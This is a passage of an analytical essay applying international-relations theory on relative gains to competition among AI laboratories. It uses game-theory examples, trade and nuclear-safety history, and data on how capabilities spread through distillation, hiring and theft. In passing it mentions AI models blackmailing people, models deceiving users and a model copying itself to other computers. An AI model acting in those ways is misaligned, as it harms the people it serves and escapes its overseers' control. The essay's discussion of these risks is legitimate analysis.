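The discount factor needed is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per round. This is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.6) = 0.75 for adversaries and 0.2/(0.2 + 1.4) = 0.125, or about 0.13, for allies.

The weight makes cooperation harder in two ways. Cheating becomes more tempting because the cheater also enjoys what its rival loses, and the punishment becomes milder because the rival also suffers when cooperation breaks down. With these payoffs, the required discount factor is (1 + 2*w*)/(2 + *w*) for any weight *w*. At a weight of 1 it reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. At −0.5 it is zero, so allies who care that much about each other would cooperate even if they met only once.

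A discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. For perfectly patient players, 0.50 means that they expect two rounds on average, while 0.75 means four. If a round is one generation of AI models and laboratories expect about three more before the contest is decided, their discount factor is two thirds. They could then cooperate if they ignored each other's gains or gave them a weight of up to 0.25, but not at a weight of 0.40. The players also have to be unsure which round is the last. If they knew, both would cheat in it, and the threat that sustained cooperation in the earlier rounds would disappear.

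Governments that worry about a rival's gains can still reach good agreements, but it may take them a long time. 海老名 (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* (in English, "Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation"), models governments that choose who will negotiate for them. However much these governments care about relative gains, they can negotiate repeatedly until they reach an agreement that nobody could improve without making someone worse off. But when they care a lot, each round brings less improvement, so they have less reason to hold another. That is discouraging for AI, where an agreement's terms could be out of date within months.

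### Other games and more players

Snidal accepted that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two actors and asked how far the problem extends. Snidal gives a state's relative gain a weight of *r* and its absolute gain a weight of 1 − *r*. If the state gains *A* and its partner gains *B*, the state's payoff is (1 − *r*)*A* + *r*(*A* − *B*), which simplifies to *A* − *rB*, so *r* plays the same role as *w*.

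Concern for relative gains has a strong effect when there are only two actors, and at a weight of 1 it makes every game between them zero-sum. Snidal also found that this concern can justify treating relations between states as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the actors were not already in one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revised the payoffs of an AI race and arrived at a Stag Hunt. Each side gets 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so restraint is the better choice if the rival has more than a one-third chance of holding back. If each side also subtracts 0.2 of its rival's payoff from its own, that threshold rises to 58%. At 0.4, joint restraint is worth 5 − 2 = 3, the same as racing alone. Above 0.4, racing alone is worth more, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

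Even then the dilemma is mild. At a weight of 0.5, repeated cooperation needs a discount factor of only 0.2, compared with 0.8 in Gowa and Mansfield's game at the same weight. When cooperation brings large benefits, actors can dislike each other's gains quite strongly and still benefit from cooperating. This conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about those benefits.

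Snidal found that the effect weakens further as the number of actors grows. A state with many competitors compares itself with all of them. If two states make a deal, each gains on all the others, which makes up for not gaining on its partner. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a research summary from the European Union's project database, also describes two states cooperating while others stay outside.

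Suppose that each state cares only about relative gains, so the total weight it puts on other states' gains is 1, and that it divides this weight equally among them. The next table applies the formula from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to a deal between two of these states.

| Number of actors | Weight on the partner's gain | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 1 (cooperation always fails) |
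| **3** | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| **5** | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| **11** | 0.1 | 0.57 |

The largest change comes when a third actor is added. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) gives a practical reason to expect this. When there are several powers, alliances can shift, so a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting trade with one of them. It also has to consider whether economic conflict would turn a partner into a worse threat.

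Realists were not persuaded. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions, arguing that states compare percentage gains and that the number of states now grows because existing ones break up. Under those conditions, concerns about relative gains can often continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows.

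For example, if two states of size 100 make a deal that gives each of them 5, both grow by 5%. If one of them then splits into halves of 50, and one half makes the same deal with the undivided state, the half grows by 10% and its partner by only 5%. The deal has become more lopsided, even though there are now three states instead of two.

New AI companies often form this way, as Anthropic did when its founders left OpenAI, though losing staff does not shrink a company the way division shrinks a state. Measuring gains in percentages also changes the training method example. Suppose the inventor starts at 100 and gains 10, while a smaller rival starts at 50 and gains 6. The inventor's lead has grown by 4 units, but the rival has grown by 12% and the inventor by only 10%. If the ratio between them is what matters, the inventor's position is slightly worse.

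The number of actors depends on whether a company or a government is choosing. Many companies build advanced AI, so a company's position is closer to Snidal's case with many actors. Governments that worry about military power mainly face a contest between the United States and China, where relative gains matter most. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains could affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central.

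### Powell's account of where the weight comes from

Grieco and Snidal both start with an actor that already dislikes its rival's gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, starts with states that care only about their own absolute gains. He finds that they behave as if they minded a rival's gains when the rival could later use its advantage to attack them. In this account, concern for relative gains comes from the constraints that states face, and it can change when those constraints change even if their preferences do not.

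A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, goes as follows.

1. Two equally strong states, East and West, each expect a future income of 10. A trade deal would give East 2 now and West 4.
2. After the deal, either can attack. The winner takes both future incomes, worth 20, and each side pays the cost of fighting.
3. Equally strong states each have a 50% chance of winning. Each unit of advantage from the deal adds 5 percentage points, so West's lead of 2 raises its chance to 60%.
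4. West can keep its 10 in peace or expect 0.6 × 20, or 12, minus the cost of fighting. It attacks if fighting costs less than 2.
5. East knows all this before it decides whether to sign.

| | Fighting costs 1 | Fighting costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **West's future if it attacks** | 12 − 1 = 11 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| **West's future in peace** | 10 | 10 |
| **West's choice** | Attack | Peace |
| **East's future after the deal** | 8 − 1 = 7 | 10 |
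| **East's total if it signs** | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| **East's total if it refuses** | 10 | 10 |

When East expects to lose little by fighting, it turns down a profitable deal because West would gain more from it. East signs the same deal if fighting would bring heavy losses, even though West would still gain more. Its decision changes because the expected losses are larger, not because East has become less envious. Powell showed that many of the differences between the realists and their opponents are special cases of one model of this kind.

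The example also shows a weakness of a constant weight. If fighting brings a loss of 3, a gap of 1 or 2 does East no harm. Once the gap passes 3, West attacks and East loses more than 6. A government can therefore be right to ignore a rival's gains for years and then to worry about a small further gain. The threshold is hard to locate, especially if AI changes the losses from fighting as well as the balance of strength.

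In their 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons to care about relative gains. One such reason could be bargaining power, since a stronger rival can extract concessions without fighting. If fighting costs 1, West could demand a concession from East instead of attacking. War would give East 7 and West 11, so both would prefer any settlement that left East with between 7 and 9 of its 10. The trade deal is then worth signing for East only if it expects to give up less than 2.

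Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, built a model in which arms influence how states settle their disputes as well as who would win a war. The model also contains a feedback loop. A state that has to spend heavily on deterring others gets less out of peace, which makes war more attractive to it and forces others to spend more in turn. Suppose East and West each have to spend 2 of their future 10 on arms, and the winner of a war could stop spending. Peace is then worth 8 to each, while a war between equals that costs each side 1 is worth 9, so either might attack without having gained any advantage.

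Instead of refusing the deal, East can sign it and spend some of the proceeds on defence. If a unit of defence offsets a unit of attack, East can match West as long as West puts no more than half of its 4 into arms. A gap in gains therefore blocks the deal only if the division is very uneven or the rival spends a large part of its gain on weapons. By the same calculation, the inventor of the training method, who gains 10 while its rival gains 6, could match the rival even if the rival spent its entire gain on arms. The inventor would be less secure if attacking with AI turns out to take far fewer resources than defending against it.

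Trade can also make fighting less attractive. If East and West expected to renew their deal, West would lose its later gains by attacking. Losing just one future payment of 4 would reduce the value of attacking from 11 to 7.

### Preferences and circumstances

Powell's model suggests that much of the earlier debate was about the wrong thing. Realists assumed that states wanted relative gains, their opponents assumed that they wanted absolute gains, and each side derived the behaviour it expected from its assumption. Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains Powell's objection with a comparison to economics. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and they explain its different behaviour by the difference in the market. Scholars of international relations had instead varied their assumptions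 about what states wanted, and no evidence about behaviour could settle which assumption was right.

Miller credits a later review essay by Powell, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, with the related point that participants in the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state minds its rival's gains depends on its security, including how easy it is to attack. Saying that an agreement failed because the states cared about relative gains therefore leaves unexplained why they cared so much.

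Miller goes further and argues that when states bargain over something fixed, such as territory, all gains are relative, since one side can get more only if the other gets less. In 1993, for example, India and China agreed to respect a border that China had largely imposed after their 1962 war. Miller counts this as a relative loss for India, which had wanted more, and treats any resulting goodwill as a separate benefit. For AI companies, market share is fixed in this sense, but the productivity gained from a better training method is not.

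When making a decision, a laboratory's leaders should estimate *w* from the situation rather than from how competitive they feel. They should ask what a rival could do with an advance, how likely the rival is to do it, and how much harm would result.

### A rule for the laboratory

The same weights can describe a laboratory that is deciding whether to develop the new training method. The following rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

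net value = own gain − (*w* × *s* × own gain), with the part in brackets subtracted for each rival

As before, the laboratory gains 10 and the spillover share *s* is 0.6, so each rival that gets the method gains 6.

| Situation | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| **One rival, weight 0.4** | 10 − 2.4 | 7.6 |
| **One rival, weight 1** | 10 − 6 | 4 |
| **Two rivals, weight 1 each** | 10 − 6 − 6 | −2 |
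| **Two rivals, weight 1 divided between them** | 10 − 3 − 3 | 4 |
| **The same, but only one rival gets the method** | 10 − 3 | 7 |

With a single rival, the laboratory comes out ahead unless *w* × *s* is more than 1. For that to happen, the rival must gain more than the laboratory does, or each unit of the rival's gain must do the laboratory more than one unit of harm. A rival with more chips could gain 12, for example, and an advance that allowed a devastating attack could harm the victim far more than it benefited the attacker. In ordinary commercial competition, however, a laboratory with one rival would seldom have reason to give up an advance just because its rival also gained from it.

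With two rivals, the result depends on how the laboratory assigns its weights. If it gives each rival a weight of 1, the advance is a loss. If it splits a total weight of 1 between them, the value returns to 4, as it was with one rival. Much of Snidal's result depends on this division. Without it, a new competitor adds to the harm from any advance that reaches everyone.

Dividing the weight among rivals keeps the total loss from growing as their number rises, but the loss shrinks only when some rivals get nothing, as in the last row. Snidal's two states deal with each other and leave the rest out. A laboratory can do the same by licensing a method to one partner. If it publishes the method instead, all its rivals gain, and having more rivals does not put it ahead of any of them.

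Whether it is reasonable to divide the weight among rivals depends on why a rival's gain hurts the laboratory. If the laboratory cares about its average standing in a market, each competitor matters less when there are more of them. Rivals may also hold one another in check, as Liberman expects of states with shifting alliances. If the laboratory fears attack, dividing the weight makes less sense, because a second attacker does not make the first less dangerous. Two rivals who work together could even warrant more weight than the sum of their separate weights.

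The rule should count only the difference the decision makes. If the rival would soon have discovered enough by itself to gain 4 of its 6, the laboratory is responsible for only the other 2. With one rival at a weight of 0.4, the loss falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Likewise, the laboratory should count only the part of its own 10 that it would not have gained by waiting for someone else to make the discovery.

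### Adding a shared hazard

So far the rule includes only losses of position, such as customers, influence and security against the rival. A safety-minded laboratory also has to count the shared hazard, which adds two more losses, one for the laboratory's own capability and one for each rival's:

net value = own gain − loss of position − hazard from own gain − hazard from rivals' gains

Suppose each unit of the laboratory's gain adds 0.1 to its expected loss from a catastrophe, and each unit of a rival's gain adds 0.3 because rivals are less careful. The laboratory's gain of 10 then adds 1 to its expected loss, and a rival's gain of 6 adds 1.8. The next table keeps the total weight for position at 0.4 and divides it among all the rivals, which is the assumption most favorable to Snidal's argument.

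| Number of rivals | Loss of position | Hazard from own gain | Hazard from rivals | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| **2** | 2.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| **4** | 2.4 | 1 | 7.2 | −0.6 |

As more rivals benefit from an advance, the laboratory's loss of position stays the same, but the hazard grows until the advance is no longer worth having. A laboratory can reasonably worry less about being overtaken by any one of four competitors than by a single one, but not about accidents, since four careless developers have more chances to cause one. Adding the rivals' hazards together is a fair approximation when the risks are small and independent, but it overstates the danger if all the models have the same flaw and would fail together.

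A rival's gain can also reduce the hazard. Suppose the advance is a way to stop models from deceiving their users, and each unit a rival adopts lowers the laboratory's expected loss from a catastrophe by 0.5. The rival's gain of 6 units still weakens the laboratory's position by 2.4, but it lowers the expected loss by 3, so the laboratory is better off sharing. It should welcome spillover whenever each unit reduces the hazard by more than *w*. A laboratory in a fierce commercial contest could therefore rationally keep a useful safety method to itself, even though the world would be safer if everyone had it. This is an argument for reducing the commercial disadvantage of sharing, for example by having all laboratories exchange their safety methods at once.

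Nobody has good estimates of these hazards, and they may not rise steadily with capability. For example, further gains in capability might add almost nothing to the risk until a model can copy itself to other computers, and then add a great deal.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

The states in Grieco's theory want to survive and stay independent, so they have an obvious reason to care about their position. A safety-minded actor's reason is less direct. Insofar as it aims to prevent a catastrophe, it should mind losing its lead only to the extent that it would act better than whoever replaces it.

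That makes it possible to estimate the weight. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm of 100, and its chance is 10% if the laboratory leads and 15% if its rival does. Losing the lead then adds 5 to the expected harm. If each unit the rival gains raises its chance of taking the lead by 2 percentage points, that unit adds 0.02 × 5 to the expected harm, so the weight is 0.1. The weight would be 0.8 if the chance of catastrophe under the rival were 50%, and zero if the two were equally careful. If the rival were more careful, the weight would be negative, because falling behind would reduce the expected harm.

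A laboratory is a poor judge of those percentages, because its employees know their own good intentions but see mostly their competitors' products. If two laboratories each believe that the other would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe, both will act on a weight of 0.8, though at least one of them is wrong. For cooperation to hold at this weight, Gowa and Mansfield's game requires a discount factor of 0.93, or about 14 expected rounds. Cooperation can therefore become almost impossible even if both laboratories are sincere about safety. Inspections or shared test results could help, because evidence that a rival is careful lowers the weight even if nobody's goals change.

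A democratic government may reasonably fear that an authoritarian rival would use advanced AI to coerce it, even if the rival made no technical mistakes. That gives the government a reason to care about who leads, regardless of which of them has the better safety engineers. A company can make the same argument about a foreign competitor, but it is harder to make about another company under the same laws.

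Because the hazard is shared, even an ally's gain can hurt the laboratory. In Gowa and Mansfield's example an ally's gain is beneficial, and at a weight of −0.40 an ally's gain of 6 is worth 2.4 to the laboratory. But if each unit of the ally's capability adds 0.5 to the laboratory's expected loss from an accident, the same gain adds 3 to that loss, leaving the laboratory 0.6 worse off than if the ally did not have the method.

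Powell's mechanism fits governments better than companies, because companies in the same country cannot lawfully attack one another, even if attacking would be easy. A company's advantage grows as it spends its extra revenue on chips and staff that its rival then cannot have. The rival's losses are therefore more likely to be gradual, and a constant weight describes them better. For two governments that might fight, the threshold in Powell's model matters more, and using an average weight could make a rival's next advance look harmless when it would be dangerous.

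## How states have treated their rivals' gains

If governments treat a rival's gain as a loss, they should trade more with allies than with countries they might have to fight. Gowa and Mansfield tested this prediction in 1993 using exports among seven major powers in nine years between 1905 and 1985. Because large economies and neighbouring countries trade more, they controlled for size and distance when estimating the effect of alliances.

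The coefficient for an alliance averaged about 1.09. Because the model predicts the logarithm of exports, this means two allies were expected to export about three times as much (e^1.09) to each other as two powers of the same size and distance apart without an alliance. Even a coefficient two standard errors lower, near the low end of what the data make plausible, would mean that an alliance more than doubled exports.

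Most of the effect came from the years after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union each led a bloc. This fits the theory, since a government in a divided world could expect its allies to remain allies and so could safely help them grow. Earlier alliances were less dependable. Italy, for example, entered the First World War against its former allies.

The study measures exports, though, not how much each side gained from them. The figures would look the same if governments disliked any growth in an enemy's economy, even growth smaller than their own. Trade between the Cold War blocs would also have been low even without any fear of war, because communist governments planned their foreign trade and directed much of it to one another. And seven countries make at most 42 exporter-importer pairs in a year, so a few unusual relationships can have a large effect on the result.

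Liberman argued more broadly that such studies exaggerated how much states feared their rivals' gains, because they had not separated policies meant to make a country safer from policies meant to make it richer. A tariff meant to protect steelworkers looks the same in the statistics as one meant to weaken an enemy. He examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains mattered little when there were several great powers.

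### When cutting trade hurts the rival more

A government that keeps trading with a rival may still care a great deal about relative gains. In *Compound Containment*, Kim (2022) examines when leading powers that were already strengthening their military position against a challenger also restricted trade.

| Leading power and challenger | Period | Broad economic restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain and Germany** | 1898–1914 | No |
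| **United States and Japan** | 1939–1941 | Yes |
| **United States and the Soviet Union** | 1947–1950 | Yes |
| **United States and the Soviet Union** | Last year of the Carter administration | Yes |
| **United States and the Soviet Union** | Reagan administration, to 1985 | Largely not |
| **United States and China** | 2009–2016 | No |

Kim's explanation is that ending trade hurts both sides, but the side that can more easily find other partners loses less. Suppose that Britain would lose 5 units from a break and Germany 3. Britain would lose 2 units relative to Germany, so even a British government that cared only about relative gains would keep trading. If Britain would lose 2 units and Germany 6, a break would make sense for any British government that considered each unit Germany lost to be worth more than a third of a unit to Britain. Kim also considers whether business lobbies or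 a belief that trade brings peace can explain these decisions, and finds those explanations less convincing.

Britain responded to Germany's growth by building battleships rather than restricting trade. This roughly fits the argument in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that a state able to arm itself has little reason to refuse profitable trade.

Liberman and Kim may both be right about Japan, though they appear to disagree. The United States sold Japan oil for years while Japan was fighting in China, and cut off sales only in the summer of 1941. This looks like the threshold in Powell's model, where a government tolerates a rival's gains until war seems close. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the embargo began. The embargo was one cause of the attack, because it gave Japan's leaders a reason to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia before their reserves ran out.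 Economic conflict had therefore made a threat worse, as Liberman warns it can.

China had many other trading partners between 2009 and 2016, and the Obama administration moved forces to the western Pacific without targeting China's dependence on trade. The later American controls on advanced AI chips fit Kim's theory better than a general trade war would, because China has few other suppliers of such chips.

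### Trade during wars

Some governments have kept trading with countries they were fighting. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compares trade trends for seven pairs of states since 1870, before and after a war began. In most cases the war had no significant effect on the trend, although trade sometimes fell temporarily.

*Trade in War* explains wartime trade between enemies product by product. A government bans the sale of a product only when the enemy could soon turn it into military strength and the ban would lose the government little revenue. A gain that takes the enemy years will come too late for the current war, while giving up a lot of revenue could weaken the state in later wars. At the start of the First World War, Britain restricted only a fifth of the goods it eventually kept from its enemies.

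For AI, this suggests asking how soon a rival could use an advance, as well as how much it would gain. A competitor could start using a published training method within months, while a better process for making chips might take years to introduce in a factory. The chip process could be worth more eventually but matter less if the contest is decided in two years. A laboratory that thinks the decisive period is ten years away can't discount the chip process for this reason, because its rivals could have time to use it.

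### Keeping knowledge from an ally

Governments do not always welcome their allies' gains, though Gowa and Mansfield's results might suggest that they do. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policy toward Japan in the 1980s (quoted in Yeung and Quek, 2022, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*).

One of the disputes concerned the FSX, a fighter that Japan first wanted to develop itself and then agreed to develop with the United States. *The dangers of sharing knowledge with friends* (2024) traces the history. After the Second World War, the United States helped Japan rebuild its aircraft industry because it wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union and did not see Japan as a serious competitor. Japanese companies moved from repairing American aircraft to assembling them from kits, and then to making more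 and more of the parts. Each step required the Americans to transfer more technology.

By the 1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in several industries, and American officials feared that aircraft would be next. The Commerce Department asked whether the FSX would teach Japan enough about designing a whole aircraft to eventually challenge companies like Boeing. Japan was still far behind. In 1978 its output of engines and airframes was worth about 5% of America's, and its airliner of the 1960s had been a commercial failure.

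The United States signed the agreement but, to keep Japanese engineers from learning too much, attached export controls, which it had used mainly against the Soviet bloc. Similar limits had already applied when Japan began building the American F-15 fighter, and the most sensitive electronics came as "black boxes" that Japanese engineers could not open. When several hundred engineers from Boeing's Japanese partners came to Seattle to work on airliners, Boeing also told them only what they needed to know.

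Officials had come to see knowledge as more important than equipment. The Bucy Report, a Pentagon study from the 1970s, had argued that export controls should concentrate on know-how, which people usually pass on face to face. Learning to design an aircraft helps a country more than buying one, because it can then go on to design others.

The FSX is good evidence that a government can weigh an ally's gain heavily, but it also supports Liberman's complaint. Much of the fear was about Boeing's market, and it is hard to say how much of the policy was about American security. Officials no longer separated the two and called both "economic security". Mastanduno, quoted in E-International Relations, warned that this way of thinking can encourage "the twin evils of protectionism and nationalism".

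### What the public will accept

Experiments can separate motives that trade policy mixes together, because researchers control what people are told. In work published in 2002, David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He chose the other country at random from Russia, China, Japan and Canada. People were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

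Fear of economic competition is a better guess at the reason for those answers than fear of military danger, since Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and Japan was an ally. But Rousseau's question varied only the partner, not the size of the gains, so the answers cannot show how many people would have preferred a more equal agreement.

In an experiment by Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro, American respondents were most in favour of restricting trade when the United States gained less than a partner that was both rich and an enemy. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim instead kept the number of American jobs gained the same and varied what happened to jobs abroad. Across a national sample, people supported the policy as long as it created jobs at home, whatever happened to jobs abroad. But people who thought that one country's jobs came at another's expense, or who preferred some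 groups to dominate others, were more opposed to a policy that also helped the partner.

Yeung and Quek, who review these studies, ran their own experiment during the trade war between the United States and China. When both countries gained, people wanted their own to gain more. When the other country lost, concern about the harm offset that preference, and this was true whether the other country was China or unnamed.

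This does not fit an actor who puts a constant negative weight on its rival's payoff, because that actor should be happier the more the rival loses. It suggests that a government could win support for getting ahead more easily than for holding a rival back. But this evidence is about trade, and people might feel quite differently about a technology that the other country could use in a war. Governments also often know things about a rival's weapons that voters do not.

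### Making an enemy's weapons safer

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI safety, because a nuclear accident could harm both sides, so a government has a reason to help its enemy prevent one. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to examine why the United States has sometimes given this help and sometimes refused it.

| Recipient | Period | Methods | American decision |
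|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| **China** | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| **Russia** | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| **Pakistan** | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |

Permissive action links show the difference between basic and complex methods. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The early ones were simple enough that a competent engineer who knew the idea could work out much of the rest. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States could encourage the Soviets to adopt the locks without letting their scientists look inside an American warhead.

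Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep into the weapon to stop a thief from cutting them out, so explaining how they worked could mean explaining the warhead too. Written instructions would not have been enough anyway, because much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside someone who already has it.

Ding argues that a state cannot learn a complex safety method from another without close contact, which also gives each side more chances to discover the other's secrets. Scientists who have worked together for years can manage this risk better, because they know which questions they can ask and trust one another not to push further. So whether a state can share such a method depends partly on whether its scientists already know their counterparts.

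The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information about the safety and security of warheads.

Cooperation with China never went as far, and the United States did not share the locks on its nuclear weapons. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late and was eager to learn. But the two countries' weapons laboratories began to work together only in the 1990s, and American accusations of Chinese spying ended that work before the decade was over.

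The United States later helped China with a less sensitive problem, protecting nuclear material. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official contacts. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

The United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not provide locks for the weapons themselves. Pakistan had its own reason to be wary of American locks, which might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. Some people also feared that Pakistan would keep more weapons ready for use if locks made that safer.

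Other explanations fit part of this record. A government that thought only about relative gains could have made the same decisions about complex methods, because Russia already had advanced warheads and would have learned little about weapons from a discussion of safety, whereas China and Pakistan might have learned a lot. The law also mattered in Pakistan's case, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help to countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers. Hostility alone cannot explain the record, because the United States shared the basic locks at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. Four cases are too few to separate these influences.

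Ding's distinction still helps decide what an AI laboratory can give a rival. Anthropic's remedy for blackmail by its models is closer to the early locks, because a competitor can read how the researchers did it and try it on its own models. A security system built around how a company trains its models is closer to the later locks, because the company could hardly explain the system without also explaining a good deal about the training.

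### From states to companies

The evidence about alliances and military threats applies mainly to governments. The FSX dispute is closer to a company's situation, because fear of losing a market to a competitor played a large part in it.

A laboratory that sells access to its model also receives revenue, which it can weigh against what its customers learn, as a government does when it sells goods to an enemy. It receives no payment from rivals that use a training method it has published. The long record of states trading with rivals is therefore a better argument for selling products than for publishing methods.

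Kim's point about alternative partners applies almost unchanged to companies. If a competitor can buy a similar model elsewhere, a laboratory that refuses to sell to it loses the revenue and barely hurts the competitor. A refusal hurts the competitor more when nobody else has the product, which is also when the sale would bring in the most money.

AI companies can let customers use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, much as Japan could fly the F-15 without opening its electronics. But tacit knowledge is harder for a company to protect than for a weapons laboratory, because an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor across town, whereas an American weapons designer could not take a job at a Soviet laboratory. A method's complexity may therefore slow its spread much less between companies in the same city than between countries.

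This movement of staff could make safety cooperation easier. Many researchers at competing companies have worked together before, and they may already have some of the trust that took American and Russian scientists years to build. American and Chinese AI researchers have such ties too, but their governments can end the contact, as happened to the nuclear laboratories.

A government may also judge a deal differently from the company making it. In April 1983 the American company Allegheny International planned to sell a subsidiary, which made metal powders for jet engines, to Japan's Nippon Steel. The Air Force objected that the sale would weaken the American defence industry and make the country dependent on a foreign supplier. American engine makers, worried about Japanese competition, objected too. Allegheny gave up the sale in July.

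## How quickly a capability advance reaches rivals

A laboratory worried about a rival's gains needs to know how much of its own work will reach the rival, and how soon. The spillover share, *s*, is zero on the day of a discovery and may be close to 1 two years later.

### Six ways an advance spreads

Rivals learn from published methods, the example of a working product, the product's outputs, released weights, new employees and theft. This order is a rough judgement of their importance, since nobody has measured how much each contributes.

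Published methods probably matter most, because any number of rivals can use them at once. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. The newer recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient, and the newer data 12 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only public recipes and data needed about 1/44 of the computing power in 2025 that it needed in 2019 for the same result. Training the largest of these models took about a ten-millionth of the computing power used for the biggest commercial ones, so the figures may be quite different at the frontier.

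A developer can stop publishing its methods or publish them late. It can also publish a recipe but keep the data private, which may be more valuable.

Rivals can also learn from a working product that an approach is worth paying for, even if its maker explains nothing. OpenAI did not publish its method for o1-preview and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Seeing the product does not always let a rival catch up quickly. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of the same method a year late. The more common explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, and the scores alone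 are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A developer can avoid setting an example only by keeping the model in-house, which means giving up the revenue.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had made R1 strong, brought the model to 47% on a mathematics competition. Training it on R1's answers instead brought it to 72.6% and took much less computing power.

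DeepSeek copied its own model, but companies can also copy a competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers can close such accounts, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide their models' reasoning. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to delay Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. New American chip restrictions took effect in the same month, so it is too early to say how much the blocks contributed.

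Some advantages are harder to distil. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their own users, which a competitor cannot collect by asking the model questions.

Released weights would pass more capability to rivals than any other channel if leading developers shared their best models this way, but they seldom do. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI scores at 140.8 points. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, without releasing its weights. OpenAI could choose how old a level of capability to give away, and the open model scored slightly below o3-mini, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

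Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level OpenAI and Anthropic had passed only two months earlier. Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so the new hires were not the only reason for its progress. Employers in California generally cannot stop people from joining a competitor. They can sue over stolen trade secrets, pay people enough to stay, or tell each employee only what the job requires, though restricting information this way slows research.

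Theft is less well documented publicly, since victims may not notice it or may not disclose it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. Ding had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies. Theft has probably transferred less capability to rivals than the other channels so far, but a single theft of a frontier model's weights could change that. Developers can restrict who may copy the weights, but no company can yet guarantee that it would keep out a determined state.

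### What the measured lags mean

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between when the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and when the open model's weights were released. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

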